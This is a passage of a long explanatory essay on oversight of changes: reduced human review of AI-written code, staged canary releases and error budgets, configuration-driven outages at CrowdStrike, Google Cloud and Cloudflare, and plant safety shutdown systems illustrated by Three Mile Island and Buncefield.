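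Quality showed no sign of a sudden drop. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and after an AI-authored change, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. These are weak tests, as He and colleagues acknowledge, because they miss outages, undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain. The result resembles DORA's finding that less outside approval was not associated with more failures, and is similarly hard to interpret. The missing reviews may have been catching few problems, the automated reviewers may have replaced them well, or the harm may take longer than a few months to appear.

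Human review also remained slow. Among changes that received a written human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from start to finish in early 2026, compared with about 63 hours before the increase. The company's overall times improved because more changes bypassed human review, including through a new system of AI review and automatic approval. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, contrary to DORA's advice to keep changes small.

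A similar pattern appears in some AI research code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations, including 179 prominent AI developers. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detectable AI involvement, much the same as in early 2024. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower, but weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, so a few very active people probably caused it. Among "fleet operators", who appear to be people running many AI agents at once, the rate fell below 30%. The same group's rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so AI can't explain the whole difference.

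He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which pull requests may go live without human review, and set targets for what share of the rest people should review and how closely. This would extend the old category of standard changes to code written by AI. Firms traditionally approve standard changes in advance because they are routine, but the extra pull requests at this company were disproportionately new features and bug fixes.

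## Staged software releases and the changes that skipped them

A company can release a software change to a few users first and measure what happens, instead of relying on an approval board to judge in advance whether the change will do harm. Google built this idea into site reliability engineering (SRE), its discipline for running large services. SRE teams automate releases as far as they can and use measurements in place of most of the approvals that would otherwise come just before a change goes live.

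People still approve changes earlier in the process. At Google Cloud, which rents computing services to other companies, senior experts must approve the design of any major change before work begins, and a colleague must review the finished code. Software then prevents code from running unless someone other than its author has approved it, a hard block of the kind that Swedbank lacked. After that, most decisions about how far and how fast the change spreads are automated.

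### How a canary release works

Google's *Canarying Releases* treats a canary release as an experiment. The servers that receive the new version are the canary, and the others are the control. A typical release has four steps:

1. Software installs the new version on a small share of the servers.
2. It compares their error rate and response time with those of the control servers over the same period.
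3. If the two groups are similar, it extends the release to a larger share and compares them again.
4. If the canary does worse, it stops the release and restores the old version (an automatic rollback) or alerts a person.

The monitoring has to measure the two groups separately. Suppose a new version fails on 20% of requests and receives 5% of the traffic. The error rate for the whole service is 0.05 × 0.20 = 1%, which might look like normal variation. The canary's 20% error rate is unmistakable next to a control group with almost no errors. Comparing the whole service before and after a release works less well, because usage may differ between a Sunday and a Monday.

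Engineers also have to choose how long to wait and what to measure. Google Cloud's releases typically take a week and spread in waves of increasing size. The rollout software pauses after each step so that slow-developing faults have time to appear, and it starts new waves only during the responsible team's business hours. Google recommends at most a dozen measurements. Badly chosen ones cause false alarms, and operators may respond by ignoring the canary or turning it off, much as tired reviewers stop reading alerts.

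Staged releases work only if rolling back is quick and uncontroversial. Hilton (2017), in *Reliable releases and rollbacks*, explains that Google's teams roll back first and investigate second, even when a quick fix is tempting. Engineers working under pressure make mistakes, and Google has seen hurried fixes make an outage worse. Hilton advises any team that hasn't rolled back for a few weeks to do so for practice, while nothing is wrong.

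Some changes are hard to roll back even with practice. One Google team added a database column, assuming this was harmless, then found that undoing a software release also meant undoing the database change, which lost the data in the new column. Hilton's solution is to first release an intermediate version that has no new features but works with both the old and the new database. If the next version fails, engineers can return to the intermediate one without undoing the database change.

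The harm that canary releases prevent is harder to measure, because any estimate depends on guessing what would have happened without them. Waze, Google's navigation service, estimated that they had prevented a quarter of its incidents, according to Packt Hub.

### The error budget

A canary limits the damage from one bad release. To limit the damage from all of them together, SRE teams give each service an error budget for a set period. If people agree that a service should work 99.9% of the time, the budget is the remaining 0.1%. Over 30 days, or 43,200 minutes, that comes to

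43,200 × 0.001 = 43.2 minutes of full outage.

A partial outage uses the budget in proportion to the traffic it affects.

| What happens for one hour | Budget used | Share of the 30-day budget |
|---|---|---|
| A release breaks every request, on all traffic | 60 minutes | 139% |
| A release breaks every request, on 5% of traffic | 3 minutes | 7% |
| A release breaks a fifth of requests, on 5% of traffic | 0.6 minutes | 1.4% |

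A team that tests every release on 5% of traffic could therefore ship 14 completely broken versions in a month, leave each running for an hour, and stay within its error budget. If the team released to everyone at once, the first broken version would exceed the budget. The calculation assumes steady traffic and treats every failed request as equally bad.

An error budget matters only if exceeding it has consequences. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) sets out rules for an imaginary online game. If the game has exceeded its budget over the previous four weeks, the team halts all changes and releases, including changes to data, until the service is back within its target. Security fixes and fixes for the most urgent class of bug are exempt. The chief technology officer settles disagreements about the calculation or what the policy requires. A single incident that uses more than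 a fifth of the budget, which is about eight minutes of full outage for a service with a 99.9% target, requires a written investigation.

Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* gives a slightly more lenient version, in which the freeze also ends when a new month begins. A team that uses up its budget on the 30th could start releasing again on the 1st, whereas under Thurgood's rule a bad outage counts against the team for the full four weeks.

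The error budget is an aggregate limit, so managers, developers and operators can argue once about how reliable the service should be instead of arguing about each release. Google's *Implementing SLOs*, a chapter on setting reliability targets, makes it a precondition that everyone with a stake in the service has approved the target and that the organisation has committed in writing to act on the budget. Otherwise, developers who want to release a feature will contest a release freeze.

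Thurgood's policy attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes, so a freeze should remove the largest source of outages. But the first release after the freeze may be large, which is the same drawback DORA found in approval boards. The budget is also a detective control, meaning that it triggers a freeze only after failures have occurred. A complete three-hour failure would use more than four months' allowance before any freeze could begin, so the budget is useful only if something else keeps individual failures small.

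### Three meanings of "push on green"

Engineers call a version "green" when it has passed its tests, and "push" means to release it. Klein, Betser and Monroe (2014), in *Making “Push on Green” a Reality*, distinguish three things that Google's teams meant by the phrase:

| What makes a change ready | Who or what decides |
|---|---|
| A release manager judges that a version is ready | The release manager, even if automated tests have run |
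| A version passes all its automated tests | The tests |
| Someone changes the settings of a program that has already passed its tests | Human reviewers and the tests together |

Under the first meaning, a person weighs everything, including the calendar and office politics, while under the second, people have already exercised their judgement by writing the tests. Klein and colleagues were moving a group of advertising and payment services from the first towards the second. In 2012 engineers released software by hand, following a set of instructions, and managed 12 to 20 releases a month. By 2014 they made 160 a month, and the engineers on call spent 50 to 60 fewer hours a month on releases.

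Even then, the system released changes to settings automatically only if the right people had approved them. Automation had mostly removed the labour of following a checklist. Klein and colleagues also wanted to keep three manual powers regardless of what else they automated: to roll back a release, to halt all automatic releases with a "big red button", and to override a failed test. The last makes the test a soft block. Overrides are useful because some tests fail at random, but the Citigroup trader's system also often gave false warnings.

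The third meaning has a weakness that mattered later. Google reviewed and tested changes to settings, or configuration, much less thoroughly than new code, because they reuse a program that has already passed its tests. Yet Klein and colleagues wrote that such changes have "the same potential to induce failure" as new code. A program that passed every test with its old settings may still fail with new ones.

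They described a careful nine-step process for dealing with this. Engineers first release the new code with a switch that keeps it off. They then turn the code on, first on the canary servers and later on the rest. If something goes wrong, they turn it off again. The remaining steps gradually remove the switch, and the whole process can take months.

### Three changes that reached everyone

Between July 2024 and November 2025, three companies that carefully staged their software releases each had a major outage after a change that skipped those stages. The timings below come from the companies' own reports.

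| | CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024 | Google Cloud, 12 June 2025 | Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What changed** | Data for detecting attacks | A policy on customers' usage limits | A data file for detecting bots |
| **How fast it spread** | To any affected computer that was online and received it during a 78-minute period | Worldwide within seconds | To the whole network, in files regenerated every five minutes |
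| **What stopped it** | CrowdStrike withdrew the data | Engineers turned off the faulty feature, which took 40 minutes | Engineers restored an old file after about three hours |
| **Recovery** | About 99% of sensors were online by 29 July | Up to 2 hours 40 minutes in the slowest region | 5 hours 38 minutes for all services |

### CrowdStrike: the twenty-first field

CrowdStrike sells security software called Falcon, whose sensor runs in the core of the Windows operating system and watches for signs of an attack. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways the company updated it. New sensor code went to CrowdStrike's own staff first, then to early adopters, then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. "Rapid Response Content", which listed the patterns the sensor should look for, passed an automatic check and then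 went straight to customers' computers. CrowdStrike classed it as configuration data rather than code, and wanted to deliver it quickly because attackers change their methods quickly.

The fault dated from February 2024, when CrowdStrike released a sensor that could detect a new kind of attack. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the feature's definition had 21 fields for the sensor to compare with activity on the computer, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. The mismatch was harmless as long as the last field held a wildcard, which matches anything, because the sensor then did not need to look for the missing value. CrowdStrike used a wildcard there in all its tests and in the first four pieces of content it released for the feature.

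On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released two more detection rules, one of which had a specific pattern in the last field. The sensor therefore looked for a missing twenty-first value, read memory it should not have, and crashed Windows. The Hacker News (2024) reported that the crash affected millions of devices.

CrowdStrike had three reasons to trust the update: the feature had passed a stress test in March, the automatic check had approved the new content, and the earlier content had worked. All three missed the same fault, because the stress test and the earlier content had never used the last field, and the automatic check assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values. The four earlier successes were also weak evidence. Even if they had been a random sample of such updates, a process that failed 53% of the time would produce four successes in a row about once in 20 attempts.

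Withdrawing the content after 78 minutes protected computers that had not yet received it but did not fix those that had already crashed. The sensor starts early when Windows boots, so many of the crashed computers probably crashed again before they could download a correction. This made the mistake much harder to reverse than a faulty version on a company's own servers.

Releasing the content to a canary group first would almost certainly have exposed the fault, because the sensor crashed the next time it examined the relevant kind of activity. CrowdStrike now releases this content to a canary group and then to successively larger groups, waiting after each, and lets customers choose when and where to install it. It also corrected the number of values, made the sensor check that a value exists before reading it, and began testing every field with something other than a wildcard.

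### Google Cloud: a policy with blank fields

Google Cloud's outage began in Service Control, a program that checks whether each request from a customer's software is authorised and within the customer's usage limits. Ventrata, one of the affected customers, reproduces Google's report in full on its status page, *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

On 29 May 2025, Google added a new kind of limit to Service Control and released the code region by region. The release went smoothly because the new code ran only when a policy used it, and no such policy existed yet. On 12 June someone created one, with blank fields that the code could not handle. Usage limits have to be consistent around the world, so Google's databases copied the policy to every region within seconds. Service Control crashed in each region, restarted, read the same policy and crashed again.

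Google's engineers were working on the problem within two minutes and had found the cause within ten. The developers had built in a "red button" to turn off the new feature, which was ready to use after about 25 minutes and had taken effect everywhere after 40. That is a good result for a kill switch, but if every request had failed, a 40-minute outage would still have used almost all the downtime that a 99.9% availability target allows in a month.

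When Service Control restarted in the larger regions, so many copies started at once that they overloaded the database they depended on, and engineers had to hold some back. The us-central1 region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover. Some products that relied on Service Control took longer, and Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025) recorded that the incident stayed open for 7 hours and 27 minutes. For about the first hour Google could not post a public notice, because the outage had also disabled its status page.

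The new code lacked the kind of switch that Klein and colleagues had recommended 11 years earlier. Google believed that such a switch would have exposed the fault during staging. This seems right only if someone had also tested a policy with blank fields while the feature was still limited to a few internal projects. Otherwise engineers would have found nothing wrong, turned the feature on everywhere, and had the same outage when the policy arrived.

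Google's other main remedy was a promise to spread globally copied data gradually, with time to detect problems, even where the business would prefer instant consistency. It also promised to require switches for all changes to critical programs, and to redesign Service Control so that requests could continue when a check fails. Letting requests continue makes sense for usage limits, where the worst result is that some customers use too much for an hour, but if the failed check controls who may read a file, it could turn an outage into a security breach.

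Google Cloud says it uses staged releases for every type of change, including configuration, but on 27 February 2026 a configuration change to the safety filter shared by all its Gemini AI models caused errors for 1 hour and 58 minutes. In its incident report, Google Cloud (2026) promised to add "mandatory validation checkpoints" to its releases, which suggests that the existing checkpoints were optional or incomplete.

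### Cloudflare: a staged change with an unstaged effect

Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and protects them from attacks. One of its products scores each request by how likely it is to come from a bot. The scoring model relies on a "feature file", a list of the traits to consider. Cloudflare rebuilt this file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network to keep up with new bots.

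On 18 November 2025, engineers changed the permissions on the database that produced this file, according to Cloudflare (2025). They introduced the change gradually, but it made the database list many traits twice, which pushed the file past the traffic software's limit of 200. (Cloudflare normally used about 60 traits and reported that the list had roughly doubled, which doesn't fully explain how it passed 200.) The newest version of the software crashed when it read the file, and visitors to customers' websites saw error pages.

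The gradual introduction made the fault harder to find. Only part of the database had the new permissions at first, so each rebuild could produce either a good file or a bad one, and the whole network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers suspected an attack, especially when Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosted, happened to go down at the same time. An automated test had detected the problem within three minutes, but the team didn't stop new files from going out until 14:24, nearly three hours after the first errors. They then sent out an old file, and most traffic was flowing by 14:30.

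The limit of 200 was a sensible hard block, but the software mishandled a file that exceeded it. It could have rejected the new file and kept using the old one, which would have left customers with slightly outdated bot detection for a few hours.

Cloudflare began planning staged releases for configuration changes, but it had another outage before the work was done. On 5 December, engineers were responding to a serious vulnerability in React, a popular tool for building websites. As part of the response, they enlarged a memory buffer through the gradual release system. An internal testing tool could not handle the larger buffer, so they turned the tool off. According to Cloudflare (2025), they believed this second change would not affect customers' traffic, and they made it through a system that reaches every server within seconds. The change triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for years,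 affecting about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic for 25 minutes.

The engineers had turned off the tool with a kill switch. They followed the standard procedure and had used this switch several times before, but never on this type of rule. Using a kill switch changes a running system, and a switch that acts everywhere at once can do as much damage as the fault it is meant to stop.

After the second outage, Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) set out a plan to release configuration the same way as software. Each team defines in advance what a healthy release looks like, and the system rolls back automatically if the measurements fall short. By May 2026, Cloudflare had built this system for the products that handle customers' traffic, and had changed its software to use the last working file when it can't read a new one. It had also found that its own security controls had kept engineers from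 the tools they needed during the outages, so it created backup access to 18 important services. More than 200 staff practised using it in April.

### How routine changes ended up in the wrong tier

In all three companies, the gates for new code worked for what they covered, which was whether the code ran properly with the data that existed at the time. The faulty code at CrowdStrike and Google had passed through staged releases weeks or months earlier without causing trouble, because nothing had yet triggered the fault. The code first failed when the companies released new data to everyone, so that release was in effect its first real test.

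The companies misclassified these changes. In practice, each had a strict tier for code and a lenient one for data because it assumed data was less dangerous, but a bad file can crash a computer as completely as a bad program can. It would have been safer to classify changes by how many machines they could reach before anyone could react, and by whether the company could undo the result. A small file that every server reads within seconds would then belong in the highest tier. AI developers made a related mistake in 2026, when they ran hacking tests on systems they wrongly believed had no internet connection.

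The same problem affects the "standard changes" that approval boards clear in advance. People put a type of change into the lenient tier because it has gone well many times, but that record is good evidence only if the next change resembles the earlier ones in the ways that affect safety. CrowdStrike's fifth and sixth pieces of content looked just like the first four to anyone who did not know about the last field.

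As Kitchen Soap pointed out about Knight, this is much easier to see afterwards. The fast routes existed because a security company that takes a week to respond to a new attack isn't much use, and these updates had presumably stopped many attacks that nobody heard about. Staging delays that protection, so a rule that sent every update through a week of waves would be a bad one.

But there were options between a week and a few seconds. Cloudflare could have sent each new file to a small group of servers five minutes before the rest, which would probably have revealed the oversized file the first time it appeared. CrowdStrike's update was meant to collect information about possible attack methods, and that could surely have waited an hour. Cloudflare itself concluded that near-instant changes are useful in many cases but "rarely necessary".

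The December outage shows most clearly that urgency did not determine how a change was released. The urgent change, which protected customers from a known vulnerability, went out gradually, while a change that could have waited went everywhere at once because the tool used to make it released changes that way. It would be better to release every change in stages by default and require someone to justify each exception, as EU law does when a trading firm wants to release a blocked order.

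### What a canary cannot detect

Even if a company stages every change, some faults will get through, most obviously those that the canary never triggers. Google's new code ran in every region for two weeks without any policy using it, and Knight's staged deployment in 2012 had the same weakness. Waiting longer doesn't help in such cases. Engineers have to think of the missing conditions and create them.

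Rare faults are also hard to detect with a canary. Hilton gives the example of a version that fails only for users with an apostrophe in their name. Suppose a fault affects one request in 100,000 and the canary handles 50,000 requests. There is a 61% chance that none of those requests will trigger the fault, and if one does, a single error will be hard to distinguish from the usual background errors. A larger canary would help, but it would also expose more people to every other fault.

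A canary test may end before a slow fault shows. Google Cloud describes a service whose errors rose gradually after a change that had passed its release checks. Engineers began to investigate after about a week, and the improvements they released on day 16 did not work. By then the team had released new code every day for two weeks, and it was no longer practical to undo it all. The error budget did stop releases when the service exceeded it on day 20, but users had already put up with the errors for almost three weeks.

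Other faults don't show up in a comparison between the two groups. If the canary overloads a shared database, both groups will slow down and the difference between them may stay small. Google therefore advises teams to check the service against fixed targets as well. Some overloads appear only when every server has the change, as when Service Control restarted everywhere at once.

The most serious gap in staged releases is that they miss harm nobody measures. During Cloudflare's November outage, servers with an older version of its software did not crash on the oversized file. They gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so websites that used the scores to block bots would have turned away real people. A canary test that counted only errors would have passed the old software. It could also miss a data leak, because a service can send customers one another's bank statements without returning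 an error. Google acknowledges in a footnote that its own analysis of risk covers only availability and does not apply to incidents such as data leaks.

Staging offers only limited protection against this kind of harm, even when someone notices it. A canary on 5% of traffic might reduce the number of leaked bank statements by 95%, but a rollback can't retrieve the ones that leaked. For changes that could expose or destroy data, it still makes sense for a person to examine the change before anyone receives it.

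## Plant safety systems: machines that may shut down without asking

An explosion can't be reversed the way a faulty software update can, so chemical plants, refineries and fuel depots let some safety equipment stop production without human approval. If the level in a tank or the pressure in a vessel passes a set limit, the equipment closes valves or cuts the power, even if an operator disagrees. People keep control of the actions that could make the plant more dangerous, which are bypassing or changing the safety equipment and restarting the process after a stop.

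### Layers of protection

Engineers don't expect any safeguard to work every time, so they put several between a routine fault and an accident. For a petrol tank filling from a pipeline, the layers might look like this:

| Layer | What it does | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| Normal control | A gauge measures the level, and the flow stops when the tank is as full as planned | Software or an operator, following a plan |
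| Alarm | A warning sounds in the control room, and someone closes a valve | The operator |
| Safety instrumented system | A separate sensor detects that the level is too high, and separate equipment closes a valve | The machine |
| Physical protection | A wall around the tank, called a bund, holds any petrol that spills | Nobody |

In a pressurised vessel, the physical layer is usually a relief valve, which the pressure itself forces open.

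*Use Alarm Management to Make Your Plant Safer*, a white paper from the safety consultancy exida, explains that the operator has a chance to respond before the safety instrumented system acts. An operator who responds in time can solve the problem with a small adjustment, such as diverting petrol to another tank. The safety system can only stop the flow, so engineers set it to act later.

A safety instrumented system has a sensor, a simple controller that compares the reading with a limit, and a device such as a valve that stops the process. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, counts everything the system needs to function, including utilities such as electricity, as part of the system. Engineers often choose spring-loaded valves that close when the power fails, so that a power cut stops the process instead of disabling the protection.

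### Integrity levels and a worked example

IEC 61511 is the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries. Under it, a company works out how much it must reduce the risk of each hazard, then chooses a safety integrity level (SIL) for the shutdown function. For systems that are needed about once a year or less, each level corresponds to a range of failure probabilities.

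| Level | Chance of failing when needed |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 |
| SIL 2 | Between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 |

Process plants rarely use SIL 4, because a hazard that needs so reliable a shutdown is usually a reason to redesign the process.

Suppose that a fault begins to overfill a tank once in ten years, that the operator fails to respond to the alarm one time in ten, and that the automatic shutdown fails one time in 200, which is within SIL 2. If these failures are independent, the expected number of accidents is

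0.1 × 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.00005 a year,

or one in 20,000 years. Without the shutdown it is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 a year, or one in 100 years. Engineers call this method layer of protection analysis. A figure of 20,000 years sounds extremely safe, but a company with 1,000 such tanks would still expect an accident about every 20 years.

The result depends heavily on the layers failing independently. Suppose the alarm and the shutdown both rely on one gauge, which is stuck one time in 50 when it is needed. A stuck gauge disables both layers, so the tank overflows at least 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 times a year, or about once in 500 years. The shared gauge makes an accident 40 times more likely, even though the operator and the other equipment are as reliable as before.

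### Why the machine does not ask

Suppose the shutdown system had to wait for the operator's approval, and the operator failed to give it one time in ten. With the other figures unchanged, the shutdown would fail about 10.5% of the time instead of 0.5%, and the accident would happen about once in 960 years. This estimate is optimistic, because the system acts only after the operator has failed to deal with the alarm. An operator who is away from the desk or convinced that the tank is half empty will probably fail to approve the shutdown for the same reason.

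It is reasonable to let a safety system shut down a plant without approval because stopping by mistake usually does much less harm than continuing by mistake. Unlike a market-wide trading halt, a plant shutdown normally leads to a safe state. But needless shutdowns cost money, and restarting a plant has its own dangers. One common design therefore uses three sensors and stops the process when any two detect a problem, so that a single faulty sensor can neither cause a shutdown nor prevent one.

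Either the safety system or an operator can shut down the process, but the equipment then normally stays in its safe state until a person resets it. US rules in eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* require written procedures for starting up again after an emergency shutdown. They also require employers to specify when an emergency shutdown is necessary and to make qualified operators responsible for it.

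### How much credit an operator earns

An operator who responds to alarms is a layer of protection, so analysts have to decide how reliable to assume that person is. According to HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, a company can claim that an alarm and an operator together reduce risk by a factor of up to ten if it meets fairly modest requirements. If it claims more, it has to manage the whole arrangement, including the operator, as a safety instrumented system.

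The factor covers the equipment as well as the person's judgement. The sensor must work, the alarm must sound, the operator must take the right action, and the valve must close. If the equipment fails one time in 20 and the operator also fails one time in 20, the whole arrangement fails about one time in ten, which uses up the entire allowance.

To qualify for even this limited credit, alarms that protect against major accidents need more documentation, training, testing and maintenance than ordinary ones. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* adds that every alarm should have a defined response and should sound early enough for the operator to carry it out before conditions get worse. Adding a second alarm for the same busy operator doesn't justify claiming another factor of ten, because whatever made the operator miss one may well make them miss both.

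Nuclear safety analysis is often stricter. Designers commonly assume that operators do nothing for a set period after an accident begins, often 30 minutes, so the automatic systems must keep the reactor safe on their own until then. This gives operators time to work out what has happened, which can be hard when many alarms sound at once. This is a design assumption and does not forbid operators from acting sooner.

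### Three Mile Island: operators who overruled a safety system

Just after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, several pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The steam generators carried heat away from the reactor, so the reactor's cooling water grew hotter and its pressure rose. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure. Eight seconds after the pumps stopped, control rods dropped into the reactor and ended the nuclear reaction. The automatic systems had worked so far, but the radioactive material in the fuel was still producing heat and needed cooling.

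The relief valve should have closed after 13 seconds, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for 2 hours and 22 minutes. A light on the control panel had gone off, so the operators thought the valve had closed. The light showed only whether the valve was receiving the electric power that opened it, not whether it was open. The value field that misled Citigroup's trader had a similar defect.

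About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically and began adding about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. Within a few minutes an operator shut one of them down and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

The operators judged how much water the system held by the level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor that normally contains both water and steam. They had learned in training not to let the tank fill completely, because the pressure then becomes hard to control and may damage the system. The level was rising, so they concluded that there was too much water. It kept rising after water in the reactor began to boil, because the steam pushed water out of the reactor and into the pressuriser. The system therefore looked nearly full while the reactor was running short of water.

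About 32,000 gallons of water escaped in the first 100 minutes, more than a third of the system's capacity. Without water, the top of the reactor core overheated, and the metal casing failed on about 90% of the fuel rods. Investigators concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had not cut back the emergency pumps. Too little radiation reached the public to cause a detectable increase in cancer, but the accident cost an estimated $1 billion or more.

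The operators had other evidence of a leak. The pressure was falling while the level rose, and the pipe below the relief valve reached 285°F, well above the 200°F that one of their written procedures treated as a sign that the valve was open. But a small leak had kept that pipe close to 200°F for some time before the accident, so they were used to high readings. More than 100 alarms sounded in the early stages, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. One operator later testified that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away. The printer that recorded the alarms fell more than two hours behind.

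The operators' mistake at Three Mile Island also disabled the next layer of protection, so the layered calculation, which multiplies separate failure probabilities, would have badly underestimated the risk. Assuming that operators do nothing for 30 minutes does not solve this problem, because it allows for operators who fail to help, but not for those who make things worse. Half an hour of inaction would have been much safer than what the operators did in the first five minutes.

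Operators should still have some power over safety systems. Eight minutes into the accident, one of them discovered that two closed valves were keeping emergency water from the steam generators, and opened them. Someone also eventually stopped the leak by closing a backup valve. The emergency pumps could have caused trouble too if nobody had been able to reduce their flow.

A better rule would have required the operators to check the pressure and temperature, as well as the water level, to confirm that the reactor had enough water before they cut the flow. The control room already had the instruments for this check. Knowing about an earlier incident would also have helped the operators. In September 1977 the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there also interfered with the emergency pumps. That reactor was at only 9% of full power and suffered no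 serious harm. An engineer at the company that supplied both reactors warned in a memo that the same event at full power could uncover the core. An official at the nuclear regulator and an engineer at another utility also pointed out the danger more than a year before the accident, but nobody passed clear instructions to the operators of other plants.

### Buncefield: a switch that its own test could disable

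While the operators at Three Mile Island overruled a working safety system, staff at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London, relied on one that was not working. *Buncefield*, a report by the COMAH Competent Authority, the regulators responsible for major industrial hazards, explains how two layers of protection failed on the same tank.

Petrol began flowing into Tank 912 on the evening of 10 December 2005. At 3:05 the next morning its gauge stuck, so the control room screen showed a constant level while the tank continued to fill. Three alarms relied on this gauge, so none of them sounded. A separate high-level switch should then have closed the pipeline valves and sounded its own alarm, but it was inoperable.

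By 5:37 petrol was spilling from vents in the roof. More than 250,000 litres escaped, and the vapour cloud spread to about 360 metres across. Tanker drivers and members of the public noticed it and alerted the staff. Someone pressed the fire alarm at 6:01, which started the firefighting water pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. More than 40 people were injured, though nobody died, and the fire lasted five days.

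The switch had a test lever. The switch worked normally when the lever was horizontal, and raising the lever triggered the alarm circuit as if the tank were full. The lever also had a lower position, which was useful only on tanks where the switch had to detect a low level. On Tank 912, the lower position disabled the switch. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal, but the supplier, TAV Engineering, had not made its purpose clear. The installer, Motherwell Control Systems, apparently thought it was there to prevent tampering and did not fit the padlock.

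A technician could therefore test the switch, correctly record that it had passed, and leave it unable to work. TAV later added a pin that stops the lever from falling below horizontal. This is a better safeguard than a padlock, which someone has to remember to put back.

There were more warnings about the gauge, which had stuck 14 times since the tank returned to service at the end of August, or about once a week. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle again. Nobody recorded these failures in the site's electronic defect log, and the operations manager did not know how often they happened. Because the alarms depended on the gauge and the switch was disabled, the only remaining protection against an overflow was that somebody might notice the reading had stopped changing.

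That was a lot to expect of the supervisors. They worked 12-hour shifts, sometimes 84 hours in a week. Their one screen for the gauges could fully show only one tank at a time, and that night the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack. Later versions of the gauge software could sound an alarm when a tank's level did not match the fuel going into it. That check, which is similar to comparing a trading router's output with its input, might have revealed the stuck gauge in time.

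The supervisors also had little power to stop the flow. Their screen showed a red emergency stop button that nobody had ever connected, and several of them did not know this. Tank 912 was filling from one of two pipelines that other sites controlled. To close either in an emergency, the supervisors had to telephone another terminal or use a manual call point at the neighbouring depot. Shortly before the explosion, the flow into the depot rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without their knowledge.

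Five companies were convicted and had to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to HSE's *Buncefield response*. The depot's owners and operators paid most of the fines, while Motherwell was fined £1,000. The official inquiry recommended highly reliable systems to prevent overfilling. According to Wolters Kluwer, an information company, a joint group of regulators and companies suggested layer of protection analysis as a more consistent way to decide how reliable each system should be.

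### Proof tests and bypass permits

A safety system may sit idle for years, so it can break without anyone noticing. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems* explains that the chance of a hidden fault increases over time until a test reveals it. If dangerous faults occur at a rate *r* per year and a complete test takes place every *T* years, a fault remains hidden for half of that interval on average. The average chance that the system fails when needed is therefore approximately

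*r* × *T* / 2.

With one dangerous fault per 100 years and a test every year, this comes to 0.01 × 1 / 2 = 0.005, or one in 200, the figure used for the tank. The table shows how the risk changes if the company tests less often, misses some faults, or runs the tank while the system is out of service.

| Condition of the shutdown system | Average chance of failing when needed | Expected time between accidents |
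|---|---|---|
| Complete test every year | 1 in 200 | 20,000 years |
| Test every year that misses a tenth of faults, over 20 years | 1 in 69 | 6,900 years |
| Complete test every year, but out of service for one week a year | 1 in 42 | 4,200 years |
| Complete test every five years | 1 in 40 | 4,000 years |
| Out of service all year | Certain to fail | 100 years |

A test could quite possibly miss a tenth of the faults. HSE points out that staff can't test some parts without destroying them or endangering workers, and can't test others while the plant is running. The calculation also assumes that the test leaves the system in working order, which was not true at Buncefield.

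The figure for one week out of service is perhaps the most surprising, because the accident becomes almost five times more likely over the year even though the system works for the other 51 weeks. Yet staff often have to bypass a safety system for a while, for example to repair a sensor or test a valve without stopping the plant.

Plants commonly control bypasses with a permit that states which function will be out of service, why, who approved the bypass, what temporary protection will be used, and when the permit expires. In the example, the temporary protection might be a second person whose only job is to watch a separate level gauge. If that person fails one time in ten, the expected time between accidents rises from 4,200 years to about 14,700. The second person cannot be the operator who answers the alarm, because the calculation would then count the same person's attention twice.

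The expiry time forces someone to make a new decision. At Buncefield, staff knew by the first week of April 2004 that the previous switch on Tank 912 did not work, but the depot used the tank for about 12 more weeks before a replacement switch arrived. Another busy petrol tank there had operated without a working switch for at least nine months. An expiring permit would have made a manager choose, perhaps every few days, between accepting the risk again and closing the tank. A permit could not have helped with the replacement switch, because nobody knew that its lever acted as a bypass.

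### Management of change

In the United States, the main legal control on permanent and temporary changes is paragraph (l) of 29 CFR 1910.119, the workplace safety rule for highly hazardous chemicals. Employers must have written procedures for changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and operating procedures. Before making a change, they must consider:

- its technical basis;
- its effect on safety and health;
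- any changes it requires to operating procedures;
- how long it will last;
- who has to authorise it.

Before the process restarts, the employer must train employees whose work the change will affect. If the change alters the plant's recorded safety information, the employer must also carry out a safety review before bringing hazardous chemicals back in.

OSHA's *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)*, advice from the US workplace safety regulator, applies this to safety systems by counting alterations to alarms, interlocks (automatic protective controls) and computer programs as changes. It recommends a time limit on every temporary change, because such changes have caused several catastrophes and tend to become permanent. Citigroup's emergency price limit had the same problem.

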